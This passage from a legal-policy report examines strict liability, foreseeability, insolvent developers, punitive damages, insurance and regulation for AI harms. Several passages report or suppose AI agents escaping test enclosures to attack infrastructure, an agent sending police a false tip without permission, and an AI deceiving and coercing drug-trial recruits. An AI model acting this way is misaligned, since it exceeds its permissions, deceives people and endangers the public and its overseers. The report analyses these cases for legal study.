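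The economist Steven Shavell argues against the common-usage requirement because strict liability gives even a careful company a reason to do less of a risky activity, which is just as useful when the activity is common. Lord Leggatt cited Shavell's 2018 article when he questioned why a common activity should be exempt.

An English judge argued bluntly for strict liability in Powell v Fall (1880), after sparks from a steam traction engine set fire to a haystack. If a machine's profits will not cover the damage it does, he said, the machine is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". Ramakrishnan objects that profit is a poor measure of a technology's benefit to society. He believes the cost of liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market. An AI company might likewise stop offering chatbots to consumers, some of whom are mentally ill, and sell equally profitable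 services to businesses instead.

Shavell and Weil would both combine strict liability with subsidies, and Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan's objection to a general subsidy does not rule out one aimed at particular capabilities in particular circumstances. But designing one would take great expertise, and he does not expect a legislature to try. If the government instead reimbursed developers after each successful claim, it would in effect be compensating AI victims itself, which it could do without making them sue first.

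Ramakrishnan is persuasive about products that the public uses, but his argument has less force against the English rule. Lord Leggatt was concerned with fairness between two parties, and a benefit to the community does not explain why the person whose land is polluted should pay for it. Ramakrishnan is concerned with how a rule changes what companies offer. Lord Leggatt's reasoning will satisfy someone who cares mainly about uncompensated victims, but not someone who cares mainly about losing useful products.

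### Foreseeing the kind of damage

The leading English case on foreseeability is Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather, which the House of Lords decided in December 1993. Small amounts of solvent regularly spilled onto a tannery's floor and soaked into the ground. The solvent travelled through underground water to a borehole about 1.3 miles away and made the water unfit to drink. The water company that owned the borehole sued the tannery and lost.

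Lord Goff's reasoning depended on whether the kind of damage was foreseeable, rather than whether the escape was. When the spills happened, a sensible supervisor at the tannery might have expected someone to be overcome by fumes after a large one, but nobody would have expected small spills to pollute a distant water supply. Knowledge that the solvent was harmful in some way was therefore not enough for liability.

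In Cambridge Water, the solvent was deep underground and beyond the tannery's control by the time anyone understood the danger. Lord Goff refused to impose strict liability for the damage the solvent continued to cause. Published model weights are similar because the developer cannot recall them. If a new kind of harm becomes foreseeable only after publication, the case suggests that the developer is not strictly liable for it.

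Canadian law is less settled. In Smith v Inco (2011), homeowners in Port Colborne, Ontario, sued over nickel that a refinery had deposited on their land for decades. The Ontario Court of Appeal overturned a C$36 million award, partly because it considered a refinery in an industrial area an ordinary use of land. The court spoke favourably of requiring the kind of damage to be foreseeable but did not need to decide the point. Its approach to industrial areas is hard to reconcile with Rubis.

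American law sets a similar limit through a different rule, under which strict liability extends only to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In Foster v Preston Mill (1954), mother mink on a farm killed their young after being frightened by blasting more than two miles away. The Supreme Court of Washington refused to apply strict liability, reasoning that people regard blasting as dangerous because of its flying debris and shock waves, not its effect on nervous animals.

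A large cyberattack is the clearest example of an AI harm that developers have foreseen. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicting a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open models. It also cites an Axios report that officials at OpenAI and Anthropic expect a major incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water. If an agent broke out of a test and disabled a town's pumps, and sewage flooded several houses, the developer could hardly call that kind of damage unforeseeable.

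An incident at Anthropic is much harder to classify. Kahn reports that one of the company's internal research agents sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was flagged as spam and did no damage. If officers had believed it and broken down an innocent man's door, the developer would have called the damage unforeseeable, since no developer seems to have warned of anything so specific. The householder would have described it more broadly, as property damage caused by an agent acting without permission on the internet. English courts sometimes accept a broad description. In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), a boy recovered for burns from an exploding paraffin lamp because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. But the Lords in Cambridge Water did not treat all harm from solvent as one kind, and an American court might compare the broken door to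 the mink.

Strict liability is therefore easier to obtain for dangers that developers have described publicly than for the unexpected harms that lead many people to want it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) contrasts AI with dynamite, which is highly dangerous but causes harm within predictable limits. The paper uses this contrast to show how dangerous AI is, but it also shows why a rule developed for reservoirs and explosives may not cover the least predictable harms.

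The rule still covers a large class of harm, because a developer may know exactly what kind of damage to expect and still not know how to prevent it. Cyberattacks by escaped agents may be an example, and there strict liability could make a developer liable where negligence would not.

Using published warnings as evidence has a drawback, because the prospect of liability, Ramakrishnan argues, also discourages developers from disclosing risks. A company that stayed silent would gain only limited protection, since courts ask what it ought to have foreseen and other developers' warnings would count. The protection would be greater if the whole industry stayed silent.

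### Leaving it to the legislature

Lord Goff thought in Cambridge Water that Parliament should decide whether to extend strict liability to other high-risk operations, because a statute can define precisely who is liable and for what. The Ontario Court of Appeal took a similar view in Smith v Inco. Lord Leggatt agreed in Rubis that this may be desirable, but refused to cut back the existing rule. Parliament has already imposed strict liability for certain escapes of gas, water, waste and radioactive material. In the United States, senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

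The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill for American states, published on 24 July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous, so a court would not have to consider common usage. It would cover developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and whose models can cause catastrophic harm, though each state could change the computing threshold. The bill would exempt universities from liability, along with businesses that only use or resell a model.

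Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or accumulate over twelve months across all of a developer's models. A hundred separate deaths from bad medical advice could therefore qualify, so Ramakrishnan's concern about overcautious chatbots applies here too. Victims of harm below these thresholds and their families would have to rely on existing law.

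A developer could not defend itself by showing that its model acted unexpectedly. That would remove much of the difficulty that Cambridge Water creates. But a separate clause of the bill, on published weights, covers only "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release. If courts read that clause as a limit on the general rule, a developer that kept control of its weights would be liable for an unforeseeable disaster, while one that published them would not, even though publication cannot be reversed.

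The bill would probably not have helped Hugging Face. The July break-in killed nobody, and the reported losses were far below $1 billion. Hugging Face would have to rely on existing law unless a court treated its platform as critical infrastructure.

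## Damage larger than the developer can pay

Even a claimant who proves every element of strict liability can collect only from the developer's assets and insurance. This hardly mattered in Rylands, where the parties agreed the damage at £937. An AI system that disabled a national power grid could cause more damage than its developer is worth. Most victims would not be fully compensated, and the threat of liability would do less to make the developer careful.

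### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. The standard analysis is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Shavell observes that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would bring $100,000 in liability the same as one that would bring $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would cause harm L, the socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral firm with assets A smaller than L minimises x + p(x)A instead. It therefore takes too little care, and if its assets are small enough, it takes none. It may also engage in an activity that it should avoid. For example, a utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant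 that could cause billions in losses.

The problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing. Under strict liability, extra care only makes it less likely that the firm will have to pay.

Ramakrishnan uses this result to argue against strict liability for AI catastrophes. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% risk of disaster. The disaster would cost $1 trillion with one release and $5 trillion with the other, which is more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it would have no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful.

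### A worked example

Ramakrishnan also gives figures for a developer with assets of $5 billion and a model that might do $200 billion of harm. With no safety regime, the risk is 2%. The developer can reduce it to 1% by spending $10 million, to 0.5% by spending $50 million, or to 0.1% by spending $200 million.

The totals below are this report's calculations from his figures. They assume that the developer cares only about expected cost, that a court would always trace the harm to the developer, and that safety spending does not reduce the assets available to victims. The developer's total is the safety cost plus the risk multiplied by $5 billion, the most it can lose. Society's total uses the full $200 billion of damage instead.

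| Safety cost ($ million) | Risk | Developer's total under strict liability ($ million) | Society's total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

The developer picks the $10 million regime, although the $200 million regime is best for society.

Now suppose courts apply negligence and treat the $50 million regime as reasonable care. Complying costs the developer $50 million and removes its liability, while the cheaper regime still costs it $60 million in total. The developer therefore complies, and the risk halves. Ramakrishnan's claim is correct in this case.

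If courts require the $200 million regime, however, the developer compares $200 million with $60 million and ignores the standard. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both stricter regimes, but his figures support this only for the $50 million one. Even with no precautions, the developer's expected liability is $100 million, so no rule that only makes it pay after this disaster could give it a financial reason to spend $200 million.

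The advantage of negligence also depends on accurate courts. The developer would do better to keep the $10 million regime if claimants had less than an 80% chance of proving that regime careless. It would also do better to keep that regime if it believed there was more than a 40% chance that a jury would hold it liable even with the $50 million regime. Either is plausible, because the developer holds most of the evidence and a jury may have little sympathy for it after a $200 billion disaster. Ramakrishnan accepts, for similar reasons, that the problem remains severe under negligence.

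In this example, the developer's wealth matters more than the choice of rule. The developer would choose the $200 million regime once its assets passed $37.5 billion under strict liability, or $30 billion under a negligence rule that required the regime. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has far more than either amount. But a large enough disaster would cause more damage than any company could pay for, leaving it in the same position as the small developer.

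Shavell treated care as effort rather than spending. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. A firm ruined by a disaster would lose the money anyway, so it has less to lose by spending it on safety first. The effect is tiny here, because deducting the safety spending from the developer's assets changes its totals by at most $250,000.

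### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. He would therefore make developers pay before a catastrophe happens. A developer would owe punitive damages, on top of compensation, when its system caused a smaller harm that revealed a risk of something much worse.

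In the AXRP podcast interview *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil imagines a company that asks an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and a few hundred fall ill. They can sue for their injuries. But the company could not have been confident that a system willing to do this would fail only in such a limited way, so the punitive damages would reflect the worse outcomes the company had risked.

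Suppose the company should have foreseen a 1 in 10,000 chance that the system would kill a million people. That is an expected loss of 100 lives, or $1 billion at the roughly $10 million per life that American regulators use. Weil would use punitive damages to spread this sum over the smaller harms for which victims can sue. If the chance of such a harm was only 10%, the award would have to be $10 billion to have its full effect on the company's decision. That is twice the assets of the developer in the worked example, so punitive damages can also exceed what a developer can pay, which is the problem Weil wants them to solve.

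They also depend on near misses. A system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would give courts no earlier case. Weil replies that developers need only expect near misses to be likely, and that even if one system gave no warning, a very similar one might. He concedes that catastrophes without near misses would require other policies. He also worries that developers might remove the minor failures that lead to lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk. He would therefore set punitive damages highest where preventing the small harm would also help prevent the large one.

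The attack on Hugging Face looks like a near miss of the kind Weil describes, since agents that had left their enclosure caused limited losses. A jury would have to estimate how likely the agents were to do something far worse, and expert witnesses would probably disagree widely. Weil thinks rough estimates would be good enough if they were not consistently too high or too low.

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Constitution limits their size relative to compensation. Weil does not expect courts to change this and looks to legislatures instead. English courts award punitive damages even more rarely.

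### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also make developers carry liability insurance in amounts that increase with the dangerous capabilities of their models. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he explains that a developer could train or release a model only after an insurer had agreed to write a policy the developer could afford. The requirement would apply even if no accident had happened yet, and it would give a more cautious insurer a say when a developer thinks the danger is small.

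Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tended to cover at most about $10 billion. Suppose the developer in the worked example had to buy that much cover, at a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout, and still had its own $5 billion at stake. Its totals for the four options would be $300 million, $160 million, $125 million and $215 million, so it would move up to the $50 million regime. It would choose the $200 million regime if it had to buy cover for the full $200 billion, but that is twenty times the maximum Weil described.

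This improvement depends on the insurer charging more careful developers less. Shavell shows that if insurers cannot observe care, compulsory full insurance removes the firm's financial reason to take any. For example, a fully insured nuclear utility might save money on inspections and staff training that its insurer never checks. An insurer would also find it hard to judge whether an AI developer had tested its agents properly. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that minimum asset requirements can wrongly exclude firms with few assets, which in AI would mean smaller developers.

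Insurance does not solve the problem of a disaster that leaves nobody to sue, because an insurer has no reason to charge for a risk that could never lead to a claim. Punitive damages for near misses could make developers pay for that risk, and an insurer that covered those damages would include the risk in the premium. But California and New York do not allow insurance against punitive damages, so Weil's two remedies would not work together there unless the law changed.

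### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were seeking permission from American regulators to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any claim resulting from the use of AI in any form.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (Jergler, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also sought AI exclusions, and state regulators approved more than 80% of those requests, according to *Big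 Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* (PYMNTS). In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no replacement product from insurers licensed in the usual way.

Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) found in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, which leaves claims open to dispute.

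These are mostly policies for ordinary businesses that use AI, so they are only indirect evidence about cover for frontier developers. But the insurers' main concern applies even more strongly to developers. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera that approves a whole run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims from one error. Insurers have little history of such losses to use in setting premiums. A frontier model with millions of users could cause many more claims at once. If no insurer would cover such models, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban on developing them.

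### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when it wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, and it passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that a reactor's owner must accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, must waive most legal defences.

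The money comes from two layers of insurance. Each site has $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. Together, the layers provide up to $15.5 billion, and a 5% surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress decides whether victims receive anything more.

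No American accident has exhausted the first layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The scheme has never had to cover a disaster like Fukushima in 2011, which did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. If a similar accident involved three American reactors, the limit would be $47.8 billion. Critics regard the limit as a subsidy, because the industry does not bear the full cost of its worst possible accidents.

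*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. A shared fund would give each developer a reason to care about its competitors' safety, but ten developers would each have to promise about $1.5 billion to match the second layer of nuclear liability coverage. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) foresees disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", which would be especially hard to settle if nobody knew which model had carried out a cyberattack.

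A fixed limit on liability also weakens deterrence, as limited assets do, because the owner has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the limit. In addition to facing liability, anyone who wants to build or operate a nuclear reactor must have a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Liability afterwards and regulation beforehand

Part of the difficulty comes from the Rylands analogy. Under the rule, a developer is liable even if it met a standard of care, so the rule lacks the stronger incentive that negligence can provide when the developer has moderate assets. The rule also does not require anyone to show in advance that they could pay. Blackburn's landowner keeps a dangerous thing at his peril, but he can lose no more than he owns. Legislatures could correct this second fault by adding insurance or a shared fund to strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's model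 bill would impose strict liability for catastrophes, where a developer's inability to pay matters most.

Other limits apply to every form of liability imposed after harm occurs. Under negligence, as under strict liability, a claimant cannot recover more than the developer owns, and no court will hear a claim after human extinction. Ramakrishnan adds that liability can make a developer more reckless after it has caused a ruinous harm. It may take large new risks while the case is pending, because it has little left to lose and only a huge profit could save it.

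Legislatures could make directors personally liable if their company had not hired independent evaluators before a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan thinks this deserves consideration but doubts that any change to liability would be enough. In 2024, he thought detailed regulation might be premature. He now wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent firms or officials the power to check that work before anyone is hurt.

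A regulator can act before a disaster and does not need to collect its full cost. In the worked example, the regulator could make the $200 million regime a condition of release, and the developer would comply if the release was worth more than $200 million to it.

Weil objects that a regulator must know which precautions work, when even the leading developers do not know how to make their systems safe. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he rejects the view of Ramakrishnan and two co-authors that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives, though he would accept some regulation that did not displace tort claims. Shavell's analysis partly supports him, since the quality of safety rules is limited by what the regulator knows, and a firm that obeys them does not pay for the harm it still causes.

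But Ramakrishnan has the stronger case when the harm would bankrupt the developer. Liability then gives the developer too little reason to look for the right precautions. A regulator can require the developer to look for them, and have outsiders inspect that work, without knowing in advance what the right precautions are.
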